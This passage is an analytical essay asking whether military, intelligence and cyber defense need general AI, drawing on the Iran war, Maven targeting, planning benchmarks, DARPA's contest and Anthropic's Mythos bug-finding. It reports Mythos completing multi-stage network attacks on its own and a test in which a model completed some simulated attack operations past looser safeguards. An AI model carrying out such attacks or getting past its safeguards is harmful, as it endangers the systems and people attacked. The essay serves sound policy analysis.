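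VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent left it unclear whether there was a written mechanism or a schedule for more talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi as wanting to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi spoke more broadly than Bessent and didn't mention weapons in that quote.

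The understanding extends an earlier one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. But no inspector could easily tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. The Pentagon wants speed too, and in September it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

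The understanding also does not slow the race. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that America must stay ahead, and the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. Trump opposes international regulation of AI, but after the meeting he spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on moderate safety rules. Those rules would address the fear of a rival's superintelligence only if they covered the development of AI as well as its use.

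### Whether bargaining requires a lead

The best reason for Anthropic's view that America should negotiate from a large lead is that a lead protects the leader against cheating. If inspectors need six months to catch a secret project, a country 12 months ahead can still respond in time, while a country with no lead might be overtaken.

A lead can make an agreement safer for the leader but harder to reach. The country behind lacks the protection a lead provides, so it will trust an agreement less as the gap grows. The leader has less reason to accept limits if it thinks it is about to win.

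A country that is behind in AI can also have bargaining power. Delaney expects that if China feared American superintelligence enough to sabotage it, China would probably accept limits on its own development in return for an American slowdown. China's leverage would come from its ability to disrupt American work.

Better inspection can reduce the lead a country needs to be safe. If inspectors could catch cheating within one month instead of six, a lead of two or three months might protect the leader as well as a much longer one does now, and the country behind would be safer too. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favors MAIM, because it would keep open the option of an enforceable pause. Brundage thinks effective governance would cost a trivial amount compared with what companies are spending on AI, though he warned in 2025 that governance was advancing more slowly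 than the technology.

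## Which military and intelligence benefits need general AI

Amodei describes four security jobs that virtual geniuses could do: military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. Armed forces already use AI for parts of all four, so their experience gives some idea of how much of the work needs AI anywhere near that capable.

1. Can someone specify the task in advance? Engineers can build a narrow system to follow a missile because they know how missiles fly. They can't build one to recognize an attack that nobody has thought of.
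2. Does a narrow system, or a measure without AI, already give comparable protection? A concrete shelter protects a parked aircraft from a drone whether or not anyone has spotted the drone.
3. Is thinking the bottleneck, or is the real shortage one of factories, sensors, munitions or permissions?
4. Does the benefit require being ahead of a rival, or only having the system?

A military or intelligence task needs general AI only if nobody can specify the task, nothing simpler can do it, and thinking is the limiting factor. The third condition also determines whether a country has to reach general AI first.

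### Missiles and drones

The war between the United States and Iran that began on February 28, 2026, was a hard test of missile defense. *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports high but not perfect interception rates. A missile defense system has to track the incoming missile, predict its path and guide an interceptor to it. Engineers can specify all of these tasks, and Patriot batteries were performing them decades before large language models existed.

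The United States is short of interceptors. It had between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors left in late July, about a third of its prewar stock, according to CSIS estimates in Stars and Stripes (2026). Its stock for THAAD, another system for stopping ballistic missiles, had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that both stocks will take three years or more to recover.

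Better software could let the same number of interceptors engage more missiles. For illustration, if a battery fires two interceptors at each missile, 800 interceptors can engage 400 missiles. If smarter allocation cut the average to 1.5, they could engage 533. That gain would be well worth having, but allocation is a well-defined problem that suits a narrow system, and the supply of interceptors would still limit how many missiles the battery could engage.

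Interceptor drones can down an attack drone for less than the attack drone costs. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says the country made 100,000 interceptor drones in a year and that over 60 percent of their missions succeed. It also says that using them to down a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses, costs less than a twenty-fifth of what it would cost with a Western missile. President Zelenskyy puts the success rate at 68 percent, and each interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000, according to UNITED24 Media. At $5,000 each and 60 percent success, with one interceptor per mission, downing a Shahed costs about $8,300. The US Army secretary told reporters that a Shahed costs $30,000 to $50,000, according to The War Zone.

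The Pentagon bought about 13,000 Merops interceptors after they had destroyed more than 1,000 Shahed-type drones in Ukraine, according to UNN's *Merops, tested in Ukraine, shot down over 1,000 Shaheds*. The purchase suggests that the Pentagon believes the interceptors work, though a government at war has reasons to exaggerate how well its weapons perform.

AI can take over most of the flying of an interceptor drone. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that in a combat trial near Kharkiv, an AI-driven interceptor automated 95 percent of the engagement, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed drone. The article describes one announced success and gives no failure rate. The interceptor did not need general AI, because it did a single job that its makers could define completely. Ukraine also doesn't need to be ahead of Russia to benefit, because shooting down a Shahed stops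 its attack even if Russia has the same kind of interceptor.

### Satellite images, targets and submarines

Thinking is a bottleneck in satellite-image analysis, though most of that thinking is routine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. The Pentagon has an even larger backlog. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it uses computer-vision models to find and label objects such as vehicles, and people check the labels. These are narrow systems, often trained on military images for one task.

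The same models pick out possible targets. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* says computer vision made targeting ten times faster, and language models made it another five times faster. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, which CSIS also calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. CSIS says the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigor, but it gives no accuracy figures.

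*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students, on the first day of the war. The building had once belonged to a neighboring military base. It was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) concludes that the military now selects targets faster than people can check them.

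Speed may be only part of the explanation. The error had gone uncorrected for about a decade, so a slower staff could have made the same mistake. If told to, a narrow system or a junior analyst could do the missing check, which is to compare old database entries with recent images. A general model might have noticed the school without being asked, if it had read local maps and news. But the Americans already had a general model in their targeting system that day, so having one doesn't guarantee that anybody uses it to look for mistakes.

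Submarine detection is harder to judge because navies keep their results secret. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States announced that they were using shared AI algorithms, including on P-8A patrol aircraft, to process data from sonobuoys, the floating microphones that aircraft drop into the sea. They gave no detection rates. Picking out an engine from ocean noise is a narrow task, and physics partly limits detection, because an algorithm has no signal to analyze when a quiet submarine is beyond the range of every sensor.

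General AI might invent a better sensor, but that would be weapons research. Being ahead does matter here, because a navy that listens better than its rival expects has an advantage until the rival makes its submarines quieter or changes where they go. (Whether this could endanger nuclear deterrence is a larger question about lasting power.)

### Joining up the intelligence

Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best-documented case of a general model in a military system. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, who founded the program, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Cutting collection to half their time would give them almost 17 times as long for analysis, even if neither the analysts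 nor the software became more intelligent.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, and the army gained other useful technology in those 20 years, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would be impressive. Much of the reduction seems to come from what is mostly good, ordinary software, which puts incompatible data on one map and lets the user choose a target, an aircraft and a weapon on the same screen.

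Anthropic's Claude was the general model in Maven during the Iran war. It lets analysts ask questions in plain English, and a former technical chief of the program says language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help interpret an enemy's intentions. Defense One considers Claude an add-on, since the main parts of Maven are older than any language model and Claude doesn't recommend targets itself. The Decoder, summarizing the Washington Post, says the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities. Both accounts can be true if the Post was describing Maven as a whole. But if language models really make targeting five times faster, "add-on" understates their importance.

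Intelligence fusion benefits from a general model built into a specialized system, but it doesn't obviously need general AI. In 2026, the Pentagon's main obstacles were getting permission to use models as it wanted and connecting them to its systems. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, so the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not easily switch on other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. That work would also have delayed a much more capable model.

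### Moving supplies

The US military used AI for logistics long before frontier models. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, it planned transport with DART, a program that scheduled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time and did in hours what had previously taken weeks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later said that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI.

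DART was a narrow system, and such systems still suit scheduling because planners know the loads, routes and deadlines. A frontier model may help when the plan breaks down and someone has to read a foreign port's regulations or find another supplier. But planners can't schedule deliveries of weapons that factories haven't produced. According to Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026), the United States used more than 1,000 of its roughly 3,100 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first 39 days of the Iran war, and a replacement takes about four years to deliver.

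### Planning a campaign

Planning is a better test of Amodei's claim, since 10 million of his geniuses would be working on strategy. The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human staff in a series of experiments called DASH. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the second experiment, people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools took about eight seconds to produce ten. The AI tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked.

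In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to solve problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. They took about 19 minutes, and the Air Force judged 48 percent of their plans viable. The best AI tool took under a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were viable.

The comparison favors the AI because it sets the best of several tools against the people as a group, some of whom were junior or unfamiliar with the weapons involved. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the winning tool's developers had cleaned up all the data for it beforehand. None of the industry tools was ready for real use, and writing such plans is only one of 13 steps toward an order that a unit can carry out. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle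 management*, the Air Force's own account, mentions that people had to add the effects of weather by hand. The experiment does show that a specialized tool can beat tired people at a well-defined step with tidy data.

Before anyone proposes a plan, a staff has to do the much less tidy work of reading everything available and working out what the problem is. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 general models on this work, using ten invented crises and 1,257 expert-written requirements. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of them. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 percent for points stated in one document, 49 percent for points that needed several documents, and 33 percent for judgments that appeared in none of them.

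Most of the failures were omissions. In a crisis over Cuba, for example, one document named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners", although it cited the table three times. The models also made three to five of the listed mistakes in each brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut it off in the middle of nine briefs, which would be a serious fault in a real crisis.

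Nobody knows how bad 62 percent is, because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison, and the four planners who checked the grading agreed with each other only moderately. The test is also not fully independent. Most of its authors work for Scale AI, which sells services to the Pentagon. Meta, whose model ranked first, has owned almost half of Scale since 2025. However, a grading model from another company produced nearly the same ranking.

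The results give some support to those who want more capable general models. In three of four pairs from the same family, the stronger model did better, while letting a model think longer made little consistent difference. Breadth probably matters in planning, because no one can list in advance everything that will be relevant in a crisis.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by academics in China, tested whether nine models respect the laws of war in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, complying 92 percent of the time, while three models small enough to run on a laptop complied 31 to 39 percent of the time. All nine models planned worse in cities than in open country.

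These figures should be read with caution because three of the tested models also served as judges, and the stated test dates fall before the release of one model, GPT-5.4. Still, the gap between large and small models is probably too big to be due to chance. That gap matters for a drone that has lost contact with its datacenter and has to rely on a model small enough to run onboard.

Even perfect planners would soon face diminishing returns. At the speed of the second DASH experiment, one set of tools could write 4,500 plans an hour, but a commander could carry out only one of them. The Iran war also suggests that faster planning does not necessarily produce better strategy. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks that press reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance in the war. He points out that AI helped the Americans hit many targets quickly,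 which also used up their missiles quickly, but did not give them a good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones. A brilliant strategist might have foreseen the closure, but that would have helped only if the president had acted on the advice.

### Drone factories and weapons research

Drone manufacture is the weakest part of Amodei's list as an argument for general AI. More than 20 Ukrainian companies have raised the country's capacity for making interceptor drones eightfold in 2026 without general AI, helped by money, urgent orders and quick reports from the front. The US Army secretary expects the price of a Merops interceptor to fall from about $15,000 to below $10,000 as orders grow. General AI could design better factories, but frontier models can already help with software and paperwork.

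Weapons research is the strongest case for needing general AI. Nobody can fully specify a discovery in advance, and a new weapon may combine chemistry, electronics and software in a way that no narrow system covers. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in many other military technologies. Being ahead also clearly matters here, since a weapon is most useful before the enemy knows how to counter it.

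This claim still rests mostly on argument, and research is only part of producing a weapon. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, four for design and six for testing and building factories. If AI made design ten times faster and changed nothing else, the missile would take 6.4 years. That is much faster, but far short of the decade of progress in a year that Aschenbrenner expects. Testing can be quick in wartime, though. The maker of the interceptor in the Kharkiv trial went from prototype to combat in less than a year, with Russian attacks providing real targets.

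For each benefit, the table lists the least general kind of system that would probably provide most of it. The entries for submarines and weapons research are the least certain.

| Benefit | System probably needed | Main bottleneck | Need to be ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile interception | Narrow AI | Interceptors | No |
| Drone interception | Narrow AI | Production | No |
| Satellite-image analysis | Narrow AI | Analysts' time | No |
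| Target recognition | Narrow AI | Checking and current data | Somewhat |
| Submarine detection | Narrow AI | Sensors | Yes |
| Logistics | Narrow AI; a frontier model for surprises | Stocks and transport | No |
| Intelligence fusion | Specialized system built on a general model | Access to data and permissions | Somewhat |
| Campaign planning | Frontier model with a human staff; general AI could add much | Judgment | Possibly |
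| Drone manufacture | Narrow AI and ordinary engineering | Factories and orders | No |
| Weapons research | Frontier model for parts; general AI for the largest gains | Ideas, then tests and factories | Yes |

### When only general AI could answer general AI

Even if the whole table is right, a supporter of racing can object that it describes today's enemies. A rival with general AI could search for whatever its opponent had left undefended. It might send drones one day, forge orders the next and then quietly corrupt a supply depot's records. A narrow defense covers only the attacks its makers foresaw. People can improvise, but they may need days to understand what is happening. Anthropic expects states to deploy new AI capabilities in "weeks, not years", and Amodei thinks only comparable AI could defend against them.

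This is a good argument, and the DASH results give it some support because they show how slow people are when a problem is unfamiliar. But it depends on the attacker being able to act about as fast as it thinks. An AI that quickly designs a new missile still needs a factory to build it, and the defender may see the factory. The argument is therefore most convincing for attacks that rely mainly on information, such as deception and attacks on software, and less convincing for attacks that require building something.

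It also assumes that the defender has to match the attacker's intelligence, when simpler measures would sometimes do. If two officers must confirm an order in person, even a brilliant forgery may fail. An army with fuel in 50 small depots can survive the loss of several, however cleverly the enemy chose them. Such measures are clumsy and expensive, and a clever enough opponent might get around many of them, but they don't depend on anticipating every attack. If the defender's own general AI doesn't obey, the country also has to deal with two dangerous systems instead of one.

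Even if all of this holds, the argument gives a country a reason to have general AI only if its rival will have it, because otherwise there would be nothing to counter. If America and China both build it for this reason, they are back in the security dilemma.

The argument doesn't require America to build general AI first, either, though it may require starting early. Say America needs nine months to build it and would discover a Chinese project 12 months before it succeeded. America could wait up to three months after the discovery and still be ready in time. With only six months' warning, it would have to start before the discovery or spend three months without general AI while China had it. Good intelligence on Chinese laboratories, along with spare computing capacity and a trained staff, might therefore provide some of the security that supporters of racing want from general AI. How much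 a three-month gap would matter depends on whether a short lead can become a permanent one.

### What evidence would settle it

The Pentagon may already have some of the evidence. It could publish, or at least show Congress, how often Maven misidentifies targets with and without a language model. When it replaces Claude, it can also compare Maven's errors before and after, although other parts of the system will probably change at the same time.

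A better test would have four staffs play the same war game, one with ordinary software, one with narrow AI, one with a specialized system and one with the best frontier model. Halfway through, the organizers would introduce a kind of attack that none of the staffs had prepared for. Judges who didn't know which tools each staff had would count bases lost, civilians killed and interceptors used, rather than plans written per minute. The argument for generality would look much stronger if only the staff with the frontier model coped, and considerably weaker if the others recovered within a day or two.

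To measure the value of a lead in AI, the organizers of a war game could give both sides equal weapons but AI models released six or 12 months apart. They could then run the game again with extra interceptors for the side with the older model. If 200 more interceptors made up for the older model, a government could compare their price with the price of the lead. It would have to repeat these trials with each new generation of models, because a single result is weak evidence about future models.

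## Whether cyber defense needs general AI

Cyber defense offers supporters of general AI their best chance to show that broad models protect people, because an attack on software needs no factory. Their best evidence also comes from this field, where general models have found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software since 2025. Outsiders can check at least some of the counts.

### From flaw to repair

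Defenders have long looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, calls fuzzing fruitful but uneven because it reaches some parts of a program much more easily than others. Skilled researchers can find what fuzzing misses by reading the code and reasoning about it, but they are scarce and the work is slow. General models can now find flaws this way too.

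Someone then has to reproduce the flaw, check that nobody has already reported it, and judge how serious it is. Early AI tools mostly added to this work. Mozilla explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 but got too many false alarms to use them widely. Newer systems write and run a test for each suspected flaw, so they can discard most of their own mistakes.

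Next, programmers write a repair, and colleagues review and test it. A model can draft the repair, but people still do much of the work.

Finally, the repair has to reach the machines that run the software. Firefox users get updates automatically, and Mozilla keeps the details of a flaw private until most of them have the repair, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). A power company may have to test an update on its own equipment and wait for a planned shutdown to install it, and a better bug-finder does not shorten that wait.

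### DARPA's contest

Conventional testing misses many software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that went undetected for 16 years even though automated tools had run the faulty line five million times. Mozilla, which relied mainly on fuzzing, its own researchers and outside reports, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, but it hasn't said what that cost.

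From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Two of the three prizewinners combined language models with fuzzing and similar tools. The third, Theori, relied mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, and one of its leaders told reporters that the system would still work without its conventional parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

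DARPA hid 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams together found 54 of the flaws (77 percent) and repaired 43 (61 percent), at an average of 45 minutes per repair. DARPA's results page gives higher rates of 86 and 68 percent. Those rates would fit the same counts if the total had been 63, so DARPA may have excluded some of the hidden flaws afterwards.

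These flaws may have been easier to find than natural ones because the organizers planted them. But the teams also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They wrote 11 repairs, all for the Java programs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the following March, the finalists had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux.

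DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, which implies more than 2,300 successes, so DARPA must have counted many flaws several times. Dividing the spending by the 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 each. That is still cheap, since companies sometimes pay outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars for a single flaw, but it leaves out the salaries of the people who built the systems.

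### Checking the Firefox figures

Anthropic gave selected defenders early use of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It attributes the model's skill at finding flaws to its strength in coding and reasoning. About 50 organizations had access at first, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, but its announcement gives no cost per flaw, so a fair comparison with DARPA's contest isn't possible.

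Firefox is the best case to check, because Mozilla has published its own detailed account. Anthropic claimed that Mozilla had used Mythos to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. At 20 to 30 a month, Mozilla would have fixed between 240 and 360 in 2025. It fixed 423 in April 2026, but that total includes 41 bugs that outsiders reported and roughly 74 that Mozilla found with other models or with methods such as fuzzing. Mythos accounts for 271 bugs in Firefox 150 and about 37 in other releases that month, or about 308 altogether. So the claim is true of everything Mozilla fixed in April, but the Mythos bugs alone could be slightly more or slightly fewer than the 2025 total.

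Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing (2026) adds that the 271 bugs were over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22. But between the two counts, Mozilla built a system that gives a model one file at a time, has it test possible bugs, removes duplicates and passes the results to engineers. Even Opus 4.6 found an "impressive amount" in early trials of that system. The tenfold gain therefore came from both a better model and better tools, and Mozilla's figures don't show how much each contributed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and flatly denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, though he offers no test results of his own.

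Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, because Firefox has several layers of protection. Mozilla built some of those layers without AI. For example, it had earlier changed the browser's design to block a whole class of attacks, and according to its records, Mythos tried such attacks many times and failed.

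More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and Mozilla writes of long days over several months. Few projects could find 100 people.

### Many flaws, fewer repairs

Elsewhere, the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is wider. Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released, equal to about 7 percent of the flaws. One patch can repair several flaws, so the share fixed is probably higher. The partners' figures come from 33 organizations, and outsiders can't check them.

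Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws on November 2. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws, many of which no firm had checked, to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. It knew of 629 repairs, about one for every eight flaws reported.

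VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the results look much worse by reporting 217 repairs out of 37,966 findings. The security company took the 217 from Anthropic's detailed ledger, which marks fewer repairs than the dashboard counts. But most of the 37,966 are suspected flaws that nobody has sent to a maintainer, so maintainers have had no chance to repair them. VulnCheck also treats 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as cases where Claude found the same bug twice.

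Other parts of the criticism are sound. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, accepted six as minor and had not yet judged nine. No person had checked those reports before they went out, so they are weak evidence about the 94 percent confirmation rate for findings that security firms reviewed. They do show that when a company leaves the checking to volunteers, the volunteers can end up sorting through reports that they mostly reject.

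VulnCheck also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. This could mean that the flaws were never very dangerous, or that defenders fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares VulnCheck's count with the dashboard and finds some of the criticism fair, but notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may have fixed flaws in their own software that don't appear in any public count.

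That possibility matters because owners seem to repair their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own programs, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos that anyone could buy. As of May, maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The less capable model did more good in those weeks because its users could act on what it found.

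### The same skill in an attacker's hands

A model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on two simulated computer networks in 2026. According to Anthropic, it was the first model to complete the attacks on both networks from start to finish. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* also reports that the institute confirmed that the model can carry out multi-stage attacks on its own. Anthropic's update doesn't give the number of attempts. This matters because an attack that works once in ten tries is a serious danger if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but much less of one if the first failure sets off an alarm.

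A later test by Anthropic also suggests how far a company can separate defense from attack. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated operations, with five attempts at each. The safeguards for ordinary users stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. Those for users approved for defensive work stopped 46, and the model completed the other four. With the looser limits for professional testers, it completed 34, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

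Ordinary users are still allowed to have the model review code, look for flaws in their own programs and fix known ones. If the safeguards hold up, a company can offer much of the defensive benefit while withholding most of the help with attacks. But the test covered attempts to attack, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards also hinder defenders. Safeguards of this kind also wouldn't restrain a government that trained its own model.

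### How general the model has to be

All of these results came from general models, which is evidence against relying on narrow AI alone. Nobody can list every possible mistake in a browser beforehand, and tools that only search for known patterns had missed some of these flaws for decades. Breadth can also help with other parts of cyber defense. At a bank that is a Glasswing partner, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

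But none of this required AI that can do every cognitive task. Mozilla saw no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It expects this to remain true of future models, because people design software like Firefox in separate parts that they can understand. A model that reads code as well as the best people would be enough for this work, even if it were mediocre at other tasks, such as running a supply depot. The systems in DARPA's contest accomplished a good deal with the weaker models of 2025, and Mozilla uses a specialized system built on a general model.

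The best argument for more general AI is that there are too few people to fix software flaws. If flaws are now easy to find but slow to repair, AI that could do everything a maintainer does might clear the backlog. It would have to judge reports, discuss changes with other projects, test updates on old equipment and persuade organizations such as hospitals to install them. Together, these tasks are fairly close to general office work.

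I expect better coding models to take over much of this work before general AI arrives, since writing and testing repairs is coding. Some of the delay also has little to do with intelligence, so general AI wouldn't remove it. For example, a hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner this week to install a repair. Anthropic expects repairs to take especially long where software is hard to install, as in critical infrastructure, or where the flaw is in a shared internet standard that many organizations have to change together.

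### What a head start is worth

Being first did help defenders, who used Mythos for months while attackers, as far as anyone knows, had nothing as good. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic expected other developers to produce similar models within six to 12 months, according to SecurityBrief US.

The value of such a lead depends on how quickly people install patches. Suppose a million machines in each of two countries share a set of flaws, and defenders have patches ready six months before attackers can find the flaws. In the first country, owners patch 80 percent of the machines within three months and never patch the rest. In the second, owners patch 40 percent at a steady rate over 12 months. After six months, 200,000 machines are still exposed in the first country and 800,000 in the second. The table shows how many would be exposed with other leads.

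| Lead over attackers | Exposed if 80% are repaired in 3 months | Exposed if 40% are repaired in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 months | 200,000 | 900,000 |
| 6 months | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 12 months | 200,000 | 600,000 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a government might do better to spend money on updates than on a longer lead. The quick country gains nothing more from a lead longer than three months. The slow country is worse off with a one-year lead than the quick country is with a three-month lead. Having no lead is bad for both, though the quick country recovers much sooner. The 20 percent of machines that nobody repairs could also matter more than the rest if they run hospitals and power stations.

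The example starts counting time when the repairs are ready, which makes the defenders' position look better than it is. A serious flaw that Mythos finds takes two weeks to patch on average, but some reports have now waited more than 90 days. In November Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it would publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because different models increasingly find the same ones, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). A defender can therefore lose the lead on a particular flaw well before rivals have an equally good model overall.

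The lead in this example is over attackers in any country, which is different from a lead over China. If another American company had published an open-weight model as good as Mythos in May 2026, the defenders' head start would have lasted about a month, however far behind Chinese laboratories were. Anthropic could give defenders a head start because it kept Mythos from the public.

The repairs also protect other countries. When maintainers fix Linux, every server that installs the update is safer, in Shanghai as well as in Chicago. A country can therefore benefit without being first, provided that whoever is first reports the flaws instead of keeping them for attacks. Since a developer might keep the flaws, Anthropic's worry about a Chinese laboratory building such a model first is reasonable. That worry supports having a lead in models that find flaws, but in April Anthropic used it to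 argue for the much larger claim that democracies need a "decisive lead in AI technology" in general.

### Whether specialized systems need a moving frontier

Supporters of continued development can reply that specialized systems depend on frontier models. The contest teams built on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI instead of training their own large models from scratch. Each company gave them $350,000 worth of free use. Mozilla found that a better model improved every stage of its system. If companies had stopped developing better models in 2024, Mozilla would probably still be sorting through false alarms.

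The need may also continue. By April 2026, Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and browser. In October, Anthropic said that a newer, unreleased model had found more serious flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, including some that led to 62 public security notices for Chrome alone. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* cautions that Anthropic published these results itself and that nobody is known to have repeated them. If the results are right, a defender who kept using the April model would have left those flaws for someone else to find.

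This is a strong argument for keeping up with attackers but a weaker one for pushing ahead, because defenders need next year's model mainly if someone will attack them with one. It also depends on serious flaws not becoming scarce. Mozilla thinks the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all, although AI now writes so much new code that the number of flaws may be growing.

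Even if cyber defenders always need better models, the improvement they need is in coding and reasoning. Nobody knows whether companies can keep improving those skills without also producing general AI. Mythos became good at security because it became good at programming, and further progress might bring many other abilities. If so, a ban on general AI could also block the next model that is good at finding bugs.

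Researchers could test a good part of this by running a system like Mozilla's with models from three successive generations, on the same code and with the same budget. They should plant some flaws, as DARPA did, so that they know how many there are to find. They should also give the oldest model the newest tools and extra time. If the oldest model then found 95 of 100 planted flaws and the newest found 98, defenders could manage without frontier models for a while, but they couldn't if the oldest found only 40.

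A second experiment would have the newest model search software whose owners had already fixed the flaws that older models found. If each generation of models found fewer serious flaws than the last in unchanged code, that would support Mozilla's claim that the supply of flaws is finite. To test whether breadth matters, a laboratory would have to train a model that was excellent at code and poor at most other things, then compare it with a general model that programs equally well. If the two protected software about equally well, cyber defense would be a poor reason to build general AI rather than better coding models.

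## Whether biological defense needs general AI

A Firefox fix protects every user whose browser installs it, but nurses have to vaccinate people one at a time while a virus spreads on its own. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that AI companies still hope advanced models will help prevent pandemics. Whether that would require general AI depends on the stage of defense.

| Stage | What narrow systems do | What general models could add | What needs no AI |
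|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous material from attackers | Screen DNA orders | Help to investigate odd orders | Identity checks and records |
| Detecting an outbreak | Sort genetic sequences from patients and sewage | Compare alarms with hospital reports | Routine laboratory tests |
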